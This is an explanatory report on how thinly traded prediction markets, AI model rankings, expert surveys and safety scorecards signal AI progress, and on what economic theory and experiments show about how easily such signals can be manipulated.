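# Thin public signals of AI progress and the incentive to move them

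## What the signals are and who gains from moving them

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on a few published numbers to indicate how fast the technology is advancing and how safely companies are building it. These include the prices of bets on future events, rankings of AI models, dates from surveys of experts, and grades for companies' safety practices. For example, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the following year. In that report, AGI means an AI system as smart as a person.

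In June 2026, the Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would announce by the end of the year that it had achieved AGI was trading at about 13 cents on the dollar. Struct's tracking page, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, listed $78,000 of total trading by 504 traders and $9,139 of liquidity, which is roughly the money waiting in open offers to trade. The 25 latest entries in the trade list covered about six days and totaled about $276, and 14 of them were for less than $3.

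### How the numbers come about

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract trades at $0.62, a buyer who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 8 cents on each one. Someone who puts it at 50% can take the other side for $0.38 and expects to gain 12 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until nobody with money to spend sees much to gain from another trade. People therefore commonly read the price as a probability, so $0.62 implies a 62% chance. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) read prices this way in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, their study of 173.7 million trades. This reading is limited because a price weights opinions by the money behind them, so a rich trader with a hunch can affect it more than a better-informed trader with less money.

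The percentage a prediction market displays need not be a price that anyone has paid. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the AI company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The page showed 65.5% for a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion when Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, and 65.5 is the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. The neighbouring valuation bands fit the same rule. If a page displays the midpoint, a new offer between the buying and selling prices changes the displayed probability before anyone accepts it.

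On forecasting platforms, people make predictions without betting money. Metaculus members enter their own probabilities or dates, and the platform combines them into one community forecast, close to the median of the entries. In a copy of the site from July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. Members' concern for their reputation for accuracy keeps them honest, since they lose nothing else if a forecast is wrong.

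A ranking built from votes can't be checked against a future event. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, shows users two answers to the same request from two unnamed models and lets them vote for the better one. A statistical procedure, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into one score per model. On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), three Google models held scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 near the top of Arena's text ranking. The scores are relative and reflect how often voters preferred one model's answers to another's, not how many problems a model can solve.

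In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists and publish the median (the middle answer). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey on 32 AI milestones. For each milestone, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it arriving, and the chance that it would arrive by 2026 and by 2036. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that changing how a question is framed can shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the target stays the same.

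Of these signals, safety scorecards usually depend on the fewest people. An organisation chooses criteria, such as whether a company publishes its risk tests or lets outsiders examine its models, and decides how much each one counts. Reviewers then grade each company, and the organisation combines the marks into an overall grade. Changing the criteria or their weights can change which company ranks first.

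### When a signal is thin

A signal is thin when it depends on so little money, or so few votes or respondents, that one party can noticeably change it.

Total volume, the figure that sites display most prominently, is a poor guide to how much money it takes to move a price. It counts past trades, and two people can add to it indefinitely by trading the same contracts back and forth. Someone who wants to move a price today has to trade through the open offers and then against anyone who responds by taking the other side. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore estimate a movement cost, the dollars of net buying or selling that have typically accompanied a price move of a given size. Very low volume is still informative, because it means that hardly anyone has disagreed with the price enough to trade. Orrery's *The market moved*, an automatically generated card for sharing online, gave a 62% chance that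 Anthropic's IPO would take place in October 2026. Total trading in that contract stood at $117.28. The card reported a rise of 0.0 percentage points and suggested that traders might be reacting to new information. By contrast, Polymarket's October 2026 market on which company had the best AI model drew $4.2 million, by DeFi Rate's count.

For a model's ranking, the site's total number of votes matters less than the number of votes on that model and its score gap to the next one. Even on a site with millions of votes, a small number of votes can decide first place if a newly listed model has few comparisons and its rival is only a few points away.

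Respondents are the easiest thing to count, but the count should include only people who answered the particular question. Metaculus has listed one AI question with 109 forecasters and another, on whether leading AI companies will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines, with 18. The plain median of 18 entries lies between the ninth and the tenth. If four newcomers all enter the same extreme value, the median moves two places, which is a visible change if opinions are spread out. Among 1,800 entries, the same four people would also move the median two places, but neighbouring entries would be so close together that nobody would notice.

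How thin a signal is also depends on who wants to move it. Ten thousand dollars is a lot of money for a hobbyist but trivial for a company about to raise billions.

Even so, thin numbers still circulate, because a percentage looks the same however little money is behind it. On 10 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the figure was too high to ignore because participants had real money at risk, but it did not state how much. Its source was a post by Polymarket's own account, and the copy on the page showed no replies, reposts or likes. A companion piece that 24/7 Wall St. published the same day, *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), also cited "actual dollars at risk" without giving the amount. In Taiwan, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) presented Google's 70%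 price in the October model market as a verdict on the technology giants' strength in AI, although the contract pays only on first place in Arena's text ranking at a set time.

The platforms' overall size probably makes such figures seem more significant than they are. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) notes that Polymarket and Kalshi handle billions of dollars a month, but that sports make up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading. A reader who has heard about the billions may assume that a question about AI is heavily traded when only a few hundred people have traded on it. News organisations with data partnerships can also take prices straight from a feed, so it is easier to quote a price than to find out where it came from.

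### Who gains, and in which direction

An outside interest is a gain from how the number looks rather than from the bet or vote itself. Many parties have such an interest in AI.

A company about to release a model or raise money gains from a high ranking on Arena and high prices on prediction-market contracts about its own success. If it is preparing to sell shares, it gains when the market shows a high valuation as the most likely outcome, while its rivals would prefer a low one. It is harder to tell whether a company gains from an early or a late forecast for AGI. An early date supports its case to investors that enormous revenue is near, but can also count against it when lawmakers consider whether to restrain it.

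Investors may gain or lose when these numbers move. Someone who owns shares in chipmakers would want low prices on a bursting AI bubble and on a pause in Anthropic's training, since Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of computing power. Someone who has bet against those shares would want the opposite.

Advocates of slower development can use poor safety grades and early AGI dates, since a near danger makes a stronger case for action. Their opponents might favour late dates, which make regulation look premature, or early ones, if they argue that a country has to win a race. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. A scorecard whose publisher also campaigns for regulation raises the same concern about independence, although the publisher's views do not make its grades wrong.

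Traders have an outside interest in a signal when a separate bet depends on it. Arena's ranking decides the "best AI model" contracts, and Polymarket's version drew $36.3 million in December 2025 alone. Holders of those contracts gain when the model they bet on receives votes on Arena, whatever they think of its answers.

Prediction markets gain from attention, and a price jump in either direction can attract it. Struct put total fees on the AGI contract at $71, so the contract is presumably valuable to Polymarket because people talk about it. Kalshi has gone further in finding an audience. OpenAI's chatbot now displays its football odds, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*. That deal covers sport, but it ties a market platform commercially to a company whose announcements its customers bet on. CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket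 and other prediction markets* reported allegations by city lawmakers that four major platforms use deceptive marketing and target young adults. The allegations do not include price tampering.

### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Manipulation means trading, voting or submitting in order to change the published number, rather than to profit from a belief or express one. An OpenAI supporter who bought the AGI contract up from 13 cents to 20 so that a headline would carry the higher figure would be manipulating it, as would an opponent who sold it down to get a lower figure. A trader who made the same purchases because they believed AGI was coming would not be manipulating it.

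Changing the event that a signal tracks is different from manipulating the signal. The AGI contract pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. OpenAI itself is the main source for settling the contract, and the rules require no test of the system. OpenAI could therefore bring about the event with a press release. A price near $1 would then be accurate about the announcement, but the public would learn little about AGI from it. Anthropic has similar power over any contract on whether it will pause training. Changing the event can also be welcome, as when a company climbs Arena by releasing a better model. When one signal settles another, the same act can do both. Insincere votes on Arena manipulate the ranking, and they also change the event for anyone holding a "best AI model" contract.

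Trading on private knowledge tends to make a price more accurate. An employee who knows next week's release date and buys the matching contract may be breaking the law or an employment agreement, and takes money from traders who did not know, but people who read the price end up better informed. They may even learn secrets. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes rampant insider trading that broadcasts military secrets to the world.

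A writer can shape what the public sees about human-level AI without changing any forecast, by choosing which one to quote. Metaculus forecasters put a weakly general system in 2027 and a general one in 2030. On Manifold, where people bet play money, The Information found traders evenly split on whether AGI would come before or after 2036. The large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey's two dates are 69 years apart and come from different questions, but a headline has little room for definitions. Selective quotation costs no money and leaves no trace in any record of trades or votes.

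Motive does not show that anyone has done any of these things. Almost everyone with a stake in AI would like some number to look different, so an outside interest can at most suggest where to look. A sudden price jump proves little more. Fortune reported that when false rumours about President Trump's health spread online over a Labor Day weekend, the Kalshi price for Vice President JD Vance becoming president before the end of the year jumped to 15%. Many people might have liked to push that price, but traders believing the rumours is enough to explain the jump. Ibrahim and Zaki decline to infer intent from any price movement in their data, and standard market theory supports them. A large order moves a price because other traders cannot rule out that the buyer knows something, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the buyer is a manipulator, an insider or just someone with strong opinions.

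Some kinds of evidence get further past that problem than others. A theoretical model can show whether manipulation would work or be profitable, given its assumptions about everyone else in the market. Researchers who place the trades themselves know the intent and can watch what follows, but only in the markets they chose and with the sums they could afford. A simulated attack on a ranking shows how many votes it would take, but not whether anyone has cast them. An audit of a live ranking can uncover practices that companies did not disclose. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can see which account bought, when and at what price, but the record does not include the buyer's reason.

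## What theory predicts about moving a market price

How far a trader can push a price, and for how long, depends on how much information other traders think the order reflects and how much money they will bet against it.

### Why a known manipulator can make a price more accurate

The standard model of how traders interpret an order was published by the economist Albert Kyle in 1985. An informed trader knows what an asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price but sees only the sum of everyone's orders. Any purchase might come from the informed trader, so the market maker raises the price in proportion to net buying. In the simplest version, the rise per unit bought equals half the market maker's uncertainty about the asset's worth, divided by the typical size of the noise orders. The same purchase therefore moves the price more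 when there are few noise traders, because it is more likely to come from the informed trader. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) starts from Kyle's model and notes that nobody knows exactly how traders' information gets into the price in real prediction markets.

A manipulator can move the price in Kyle's setting because other participants may mistake the manipulator's order for an informed one. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, asked what happens when the others know that a manipulator may be present. They added a trader who wants profit but also wants the price to be close to a target, with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance between the price and the target.

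They found that the average target has no effect on prices. Suppose everyone expects an OpenAI supporter to buy about 1,000 contracts on the company's success, whatever the news. Those purchases give other traders no new information, so buying 1,000 just keeps the price where it was. If the supporter buys only 200, the price falls, because traders take the missing purchases as bad news.

Hanson and Oprea also found that uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate on average. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading is noise, and informed traders profit by betting against it. Greater profits give more people a reason to become informed. In Kyle's simplest model, which has a single informed trader, extra noise leaves accuracy unchanged because the trader bets more heavily when noise hides the bets, and the two effects cancel. Accuracy therefore improves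 only if the extra profit leads traders to learn more. An earlier version of the theory, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), explicitly let traders choose how much effort to put into finding things out.

Hanson defended the theory in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, against the commentator Matt Yglesias. Yglesias had argued that polluters might willingly lose money on a market in climate forecasts if doing so weakened support for clean-energy laws. Hanson replied that this money would attract better-informed traders to bet against them, and that prices would become more accurate as more big interests were known to want to move them. He conceded that a purchase can still raise a price if other traders suspect that the buyer knows something and underestimate the buyer's eagerness to manipulate. His claim is about accuracy averaged over everything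 a manipulator might want and everything traders might know, so it does not rule out a manipulator distorting the price on the one day a journalist quotes it.

The theory also assumes that some traders have enough capital to take the other side and will accept any bet with a positive expected gain, however risky. It further assumes that traders can learn what they need to know by making an effort. For a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, much of the decisive knowledge is inside OpenAI, and an outsider who works hard may learn only a little more than the price already reflects.

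Hanson also assumes that manipulators' trades are unrelated to the truth. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a case where that assumption fails. A trader holds a contract whose payout depends on the price of another asset, and can buy that asset to push its price up. The push costs the difference between the asking price and the asset's expected value, and it is worthwhile if it raises the contract's expected payout by more than that. If the asset's price has already moved the trader's way, the contract will pay anyway, so the trader has a reason to push only when the price has moved the other way. Pushes therefore tend to come when the news is bad for the trader, and they hide information instead of adding random noise. An AI company would have the same effect if it propped up the price of a contract on its own success only after a disappointing launch.

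### What a push costs

On some platforms, an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) analyses one that follows the constant product rule. The program holds yes shares and no shares, and the price of yes is the number of no shares divided by the total. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. Manifold uses a generalised form of this rule.

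A buyer of yes shares pays the program, which turns each unit of money into one new yes share and one new no share. This is safe because exactly one share of each pair will pay 1. The program then gives the buyer just enough yes shares to return the product of its yes and no stocks to the old value, here 1,000 × 1,000. If the program holds y yes shares and n no shares, a buyer who spends x receives q yes shares, where (y + x − q)(n + x) = yn.

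To push the price to 55%, the buyer must spend about 105.5 units. Both stocks rise to 1,105.5, and the buyer takes away about 201 "yes" shares, which leaves 904.5. The product is again about 1,000,000, and "no" shares now make up 55% of the total.

If the true chance is 50%, those 201 shares are worth about 100.5 units on average, so the buyer's expected loss is only about 5 units, less than a twentieth of the outlay. The buyer paid 0.50 units for the first share and 0.55 for the last, an average of 0.525, and so overpaid by about 0.025 units per share. The buyer will actually either gain about 95.5 units or lose 105.5, so a manipulator needs to be able to afford the whole outlay, even though the expected loss is small.

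| Price moved from 50% to | Outlay | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 224.7 | 408 | 20.6 |
| 70% | 527.5 | 873 | 91.1 |

Doubling the push from five points to ten roughly doubles both the number of shares bought and the overpayment on each, so the expected loss roughly quadruples. Small pushes are therefore especially cheap. All the amounts grow in proportion to the program's stocks. With 100,000 shares of each kind, the five-point push would take about 10,550 units, with an expected loss of about 500.

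A trader who wants to undo the five-point push has to spend about 95.5 units on 201 no shares. These are worth about 100.5 if the true chance is 50%, so the trader expects to gain 5 units, the same amount the manipulator expects to lose. The reward for correcting a price can be no larger than the manipulator's loss, so it is small where a push is cheap. This is a problem for Hanson and Oprea's argument in thin markets. If the units are dollars, somebody would have to research the question, risk $95 and wait for the outcome for an expected gain of $5.

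Polymarket and Kalshi match traders' orders with one another instead of using this formula, so the outlay needed to move a price there depends on the offers already posted. As with the formula, the outlay differs from the loss because the manipulator receives contracts for the money.

### Why later traders undo only part of a push

Rasooly and Rozzi modelled what other traders do after someone moves the price, and tested their predictions with real trades on Manifold. In their model, traders dislike risk, have limited wealth, and understand that their own purchases move the price.

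Suppose an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%. A trader who puts the chance at 80% still wants "yes" shares but sells some because they have become more expensive. A trader who puts it at 52% switches from "yes" to "no". A trader who puts it at 30% already holds "no" shares and buys more because they have become cheaper. All three responses lower the price, so it starts to move back whichever trader acts first.

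Rasooly and Rozzi ran simulations with 11 traders who each had 100 units of wealth and whose estimates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The program began with 1,000 shares of each kind, as in the example above. After the push to 55%, one randomly chosen trader at a time adjusted their holdings. On average over 10,000 runs, these trades undid only about 40% of the push, and the price settled near 53%.

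The traders stop short of bringing the price all the way back because doing so would require them to take on 201 more no shares between them. At 50%, the optimists' and pessimists' bets balance, so nobody wants the extra shares. Traders will hold some of them only if the price stays high enough to compensate them for the added risk. The manipulator does not need to make a profit and can keep the yes shares.

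With more traders, the price recovers faster and further from a push, because more wealth is available to bet against it. A push would also be much harder to sustain if all the traders had agreed from the start on, say, a 50% chance, because they would all see the same mistake in the price.

Learning from the price has the opposite effect. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader's new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the current price. With a weight of 0.4 on the price, someone who believed 50% and sees 55% now believes 52%, and has less reason to bet against the push. If traders rely on the price completely, they undo none of the push. Deferring to the price is sensible when the price usually reflects what other people know, but it also lets a manipulator change traders' beliefs.

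Rasooly and Rozzi expect a five-point push to last longer in a very high-value market, because undoing it costs more and cautious traders may not want to pay. A large trade might also persuade more people that the buyer knows something. The push itself would cost more too, so such a market could be harder to move but slower to recover.

### How rich the manipulator has to be

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It uses an agent-based model, a simulation in which programmed traders each follow their own rules. In the model, 100 well-informed bettors trade on an election alongside one "whale", a far richer trader that always values the contract about ten percentage points too high. Smart and colleagues varied the whale's share of all the money in the market and ran 100 simulations for each share. The whale needed about 40%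 of the money to cause meaningful error, which made it roughly 67 times as rich as the average bettor.

They also derived a formula for where the price settles, in which the price's error equals the whale's share of the money multiplied by the whale's own error. A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation ten points too high therefore moves the price by four points. The 40% figure is less reassuring given this formula, because it depends on the whale's error being small. Someone who traded as if the event were certain, when the true chance was 50%, would need only 8% of the money to move the price by the same four points. Smart and colleagues' whale also bets on what it believes, so it represents a rich trader who is wrong rather than a manipulator.

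Rasooly and Rozzi's outsider spent the equivalent of about a tenth of the other traders' combined wealth and permanently shifted the price by about three points. Besides the whale's modest bets, the main reason this differs from Smart and colleagues' result is what the other traders know. In Smart and colleagues' simulation, every bettor receives a fresh, noisy reading of the true chance at each step, which pulls the bettors' estimates, and therefore the price, back towards the truth. Rasooly and Rozzi's traders have only their starting opinions, which differ as widely as possible.

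In Smart and colleagues' model, moderate herding (traders giving some weight to the current price when forming an estimate) had little effect on how fast the market recovered from a whale with 30% of the money, because a steady supply of new readings kept correcting the traders' estimates. Only strong herding slowed the recovery and made the price swing back and forth.

Election bettors get something like those readings from polls. Traders betting on whether AGI will arrive before 2036 have no such measure, and even specialists' forecasts differ by decades, so Rasooly and Rozzi's assumptions seem closer to reality for contracts like that. Smart and colleagues' assumptions fit better for a contract on which model will lead Arena's ranking next week, because traders can check the scores every day.

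The simulation supports part of Hanson and Oprea's argument. Well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, whatever the whale's size. But the number of bettors was fixed, so the model cannot show whether those profits would attract new bettors.

### Contracts that take years to pay

Whether traders correct a wrong price also depends on how long they have to wait for their money. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a contract on AGI arriving before 2036 trades at 55%, and the true chance is 50%. A "no" share costs 45 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, an expected gain of about 11%. Over nine years, that is roughly 1.2% a year. A safe investment paying 4% a year would gain about 42% over the same period.

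If a trader can earn 4% elsewhere and knows that the true chance is 50%, a no share is worth buying and holding to the end only if it costs less than about 35 cents, which means a yes price above 65%. Likewise, a yes share is worth buying and holding only below about 35 cents. Between those two yes prices, the trader has no financial reason to hold a correcting bet until the contract pays. Someone who expects the price to return to 50% within weeks could still profit by selling early, but only if other traders move the price back.

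*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews two earlier accounts of this problem. Page and Clemen showed that when traders value future money less than present money, those whose beliefs are near the price stay out of the market. Antweiler pointed out that the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts of money, which biases long-dated prices towards 50%.

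The imbalance that Antweiler described makes the prices of unlikely, distant AI milestones easier to push up than down. If a contract's true chance is 13% and someone pushes the price up to 20%, a trader who bets against the push pays 80 cents for a no share worth 87, an expected gain of about 9%. If someone instead pushes the price down by the same seven points, to 6%, a yes share worth 13 cents costs 6, an expected gain of about 117%. When the contract takes several years to resolve, traders may well ignore the 9% gain, while the 117% gain remains attractive.

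The cost of locking up money until a contract pays out can distort its price even when nobody is trying to move it. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. "No" shares traded at around 96 cents for months, which implied a 4% chance that he would return. A buyer could earn about 4.2% on an almost certain outcome, but only by locking up money for most of the year. Across nearly certain Polymarket contracts, Gebele and Matthes found that prices fell further below the true probability when the payout was further away, and that adjusting for the delay removed roughly 48% to 88% of this effect. A price of a few per cent on a distant AI event may similarly reflect little more than the cost of waiting.

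The problem may be smaller than theory predicts, however. Maresca ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. The traders could also put their money into a safe asset or a risky one, and the true chance was either 5% or 95%. When the wait for payment grew from four days to two years, the average price error rose only from 2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, whereas an extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. The longer wait had a much larger effect on participation, cutting the share of wealth that traders held in contracts at the end of trading from 75% to 17%. Paying interest on the contracts raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the added price error. Maresca suggests that the extra participation would make manipulation harder, but none of the simulated traders attempted any.

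Both large platforms now pay interest, on different terms. Kalshi began in October 2024. *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a blog post by the trading-tools firm Quantcha, gives its rate as 3.25% on all positions and on cash. Polymarket followed in September 2025. Its documentation lists an annual reward of 4%, but only in eligible markets. The rate is variable, and Polymarket reserves the right to limit the total payout. Blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* names launch markets on elections and national leaders, and none on AI.

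Kalshi's interest rate would raise the expected return from correcting the price of the nine-year AGI contract to roughly 4.4% a year. That is slightly better than the 4% from a safe investment, but the trader would lose the whole stake half the time. The platforms also pay interest on a position's current market value, so a trader who bets against a push earns less interest if the push continues.

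Interest paid by the platform also helps the manipulator. Holding the 105.5 units of yes shares from the earlier example for nine years means giving up about 45 units that a safe 4% a year would have earned, far more than the expected loss of 5 on the bet itself. A platform that pays interest on both sides of a contract offsets much of that cost.

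## What happened when researchers moved market prices on purpose

Economists have tested these predictions by paying people to distort small laboratory markets and by placing random bets of their own in real markets. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides what the truth is, so researchers can calculate the correct price and measure how far a manipulator moves the market away from it. Nobody knows the correct price in a real market, so researchers can only move the price at random and measure how long the change lasts.

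### Laboratory markets

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an experiment in 2006 that fits the optimistic theory. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes its design. Traders bought and sold an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half of them were told one amount it would not pay, and the rest were told the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, which gave them a reason to push the price up regardless of what the asset would pay. The other traders knew that the bonus rewarded higher prices and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect.

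Oprea and colleagues then added observers, who could not trade and earned money only by correctly guessing whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators received a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a target value unrelated to the asset's true value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than before.

In both experiments the manipulators had fairly weak incentives. They paid for trading losses out of their own earnings, and because several of them shared the same goal, each could save money by leaving the manipulation to the others. Deck and colleagues therefore designed an experiment to favour the manipulator.

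In each of 20 three-minute rounds, eight traders bought and sold shares that paid 100 if the outcome was Black and 0 if it was White. Each trader saw a private clue that was right two times out of three. Each clue for Black doubled the odds of Black, and each clue for White halved them. If six traders saw clues for Black and two saw clues for White, the odds of Black were 16 to 1 and a share should have cost about 94. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between Black and White, and the payoffs rewarded splitting it according to how sure they were.

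Deck and colleagues ran one session without manipulators and another in which the traders had extra cash, each with eight traders and ten forecasters. A third session had eight traders, 30 forecasters and four manipulators. The manipulators took turns, one per round, in 16 of the 20 rounds. The active manipulator knew the true event and had four times as much cash as an ordinary trader, or a third of all the money in the market. The manipulators' pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, not on trading profits or losses.

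The correlation between the average price and the ideal price was 0.69 and 0.59 in the two sessions without manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them. Forecasters who had taken part in an earlier session did no better than guessing. Newcomers did worse, and their investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the true event.

The manipulators mostly made the price uninformative instead of steering it to a particular value. In the last four rounds, two manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one held it flat. Across all sessions, the average price was about 8 points from 50 when a manipulator was active and about 16 points from 50 otherwise. This is good evidence that a manipulator with a lot of money can make a price useless, but weaker evidence that one can move it to a chosen value, which is what a company promoting itself would want.

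Manipulation was also not expensive. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their money. However, the manipulators knew how each round would end. An AI company has that advantage in a contract about its own announcements, but an investor or campaigner usually does not.

The balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still gave some information about what the shares were worth, despite the manipulation. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers, because they often accepted other people's offers. When a manipulator was active, offers to sell outnumbered offers to buy whichever event was true, but the average gap was about two offers when the shares were worth 100 and about four when they were worth nothing. The forecasters who earned the most paid attention to this balance,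 which the last traded price alone did not show.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each kind, so the prices in all 16 manipulated rounds came from the same eight traders. If that group was unusually easy to mislead, the experiment could not have shown it. The traders also had no way to learn anything beyond their clue. Hanson and Oprea's theory relies on people responding to a manipulator by doing more research, and this design ruled that out.

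Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010) found a milder effect using a robot that bought early and sold late whether or not this was profitable. According to Deck and colleagues, the robot raised average prices when the asset was worth little and some of the human traders knew its value. In other cases it had little effect, and it did not significantly change the last price.

People who know about manipulators may also stop trusting prices that are still useful. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants acted as managers who could base a decision on a market price. When the market included manipulators, the managers made too little use of the information still in the price. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

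Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory traders are typically undergraduates who form their beliefs from simplified information about abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn. The traders in Deck and colleagues' markets had no prior opinion about Black and White, and they learned the answer within minutes. Such markets can show that a mechanism works, for example that a manipulator with a third of the money and no concern for losses can destroy the information in a price, but not how many people would notice an odd price on a year-long contract or how much of their own money they would bet against it.

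### Early trials with real bettors

For *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), Camerer placed $500 and $1,000 bets at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. Winning bettors share the pool of money, so a large bet on a horse immediately shortens its odds. Camerer compared each horse with another in the same race that had similar odds beforehand. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew a little extra money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Rasooly and Rozzi say that the bets were cancelled after around 12 minutes and that the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

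Because Camerer withdrew the money, other bettors had no artificial purchase left to undo, so the trial tested only whether they mistook the bet for inside information. In an earlier version of the paper, Camerer (1996) concluded that they did not. In the published version, he more cautiously suggests that some bettors did read information into the bets and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. If so, the odds recovered because the two groups happened to balance, which might not happen in a market with few traders.

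Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, kept their bets. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of them traded on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. Its presidential markets had about a thousand active traders, each limited to investing $500. One contract paid out if a candidate won the most votes, and another paid according to the candidate's share of the vote.

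The researchers made 11 attacks, roughly ten days apart. Four were on the winner contract, three on the vote-share contract and four on both, which makes 15 bets if each contract counts separately. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to support. They traded late in the evening, when few people were likely to be watching and it would be hard to check whether news had just broken. The trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in the two markets.

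On average, the attacks raised the value of what the experimenter bought by about 4% within half an hour. Half of that gain was gone after two hours, and all of it after twelve. Attacks in the second half of the campaign raised prices by about 8%, and prices took a full day to return to their earlier level. The effects of attacks on both contracts at once also lasted about a day. Rhode and Strumpf had expected these attacks to be more convincing, since someone with real inside knowledge would probably buy both.

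Rhode and Strumpf also used the pair of contracts to check what other traders believed. Good news for a candidate should raise both prices. If traders had taken the experimenter's purchases of one contract for news, the price of the other should have risen too. It hardly moved, so they concluded that traders had recognised the purchases as uninformative.

### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. They bought enough yes shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, bought enough no shares to lower it by five points in the second, and left the third alone. They then recorded every market's price hourly for 30 days.

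Artificial intelligence was the most common topic, with 103 of the markets, followed by US politics with 50. The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders and 1,879 mana of past trading in each. Mana is Manifold's currency, and users could buy it at 100 to the dollar, so the average market had seen less than $20 of trading. Traders could not cash out their winnings, but they could donate them to charity at the same rate, and many cared about their place in the site's rankings. Manifold's prices were nevertheless good forecasts. Events priced at around 40% had happened about 40% of the time. Automated programs that look for mistaken prices also did much of the trading, and they could have corrected the prices the researchers moved.

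Immediately after the trades, the average price change was ten points higher in the upward group than in the downward group, and much of this gap lasted.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups (points) | Approximate 95% range | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

By day 60, 46 of the markets had settled, mostly at prices near 0% or 100% that no earlier push could affect. Excluding those markets, the gap was 5.9 points. Rasooly and Rozzi had not planned to look beyond 30 days, but added the later reading because the effect was still so strong.

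Upward pushes may have lasted somewhat better than downward ones. After a week, average prices were about 4.4 points higher in the upward group than in the untouched markets, and about 3.1 points lower in the downward group, but the difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. After 60 days, the downward group was only 1.2 points below the untouched markets, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Among markets that had not yet settled, the gap was 2.6 points and statistically significant.

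These are averages over hundreds of markets, and in any single market other price movements soon become larger than the push. The margins of error imply that, apart from the push, Manifold prices typically moved about 5 points in a week and about 16 points in 60 days. Someone who pushed one contract up by five points could reasonably expect most of the increase to last a week if no important news arrived. After two months the push would probably still add two or three points, but other movements would typically have changed the price by much more.

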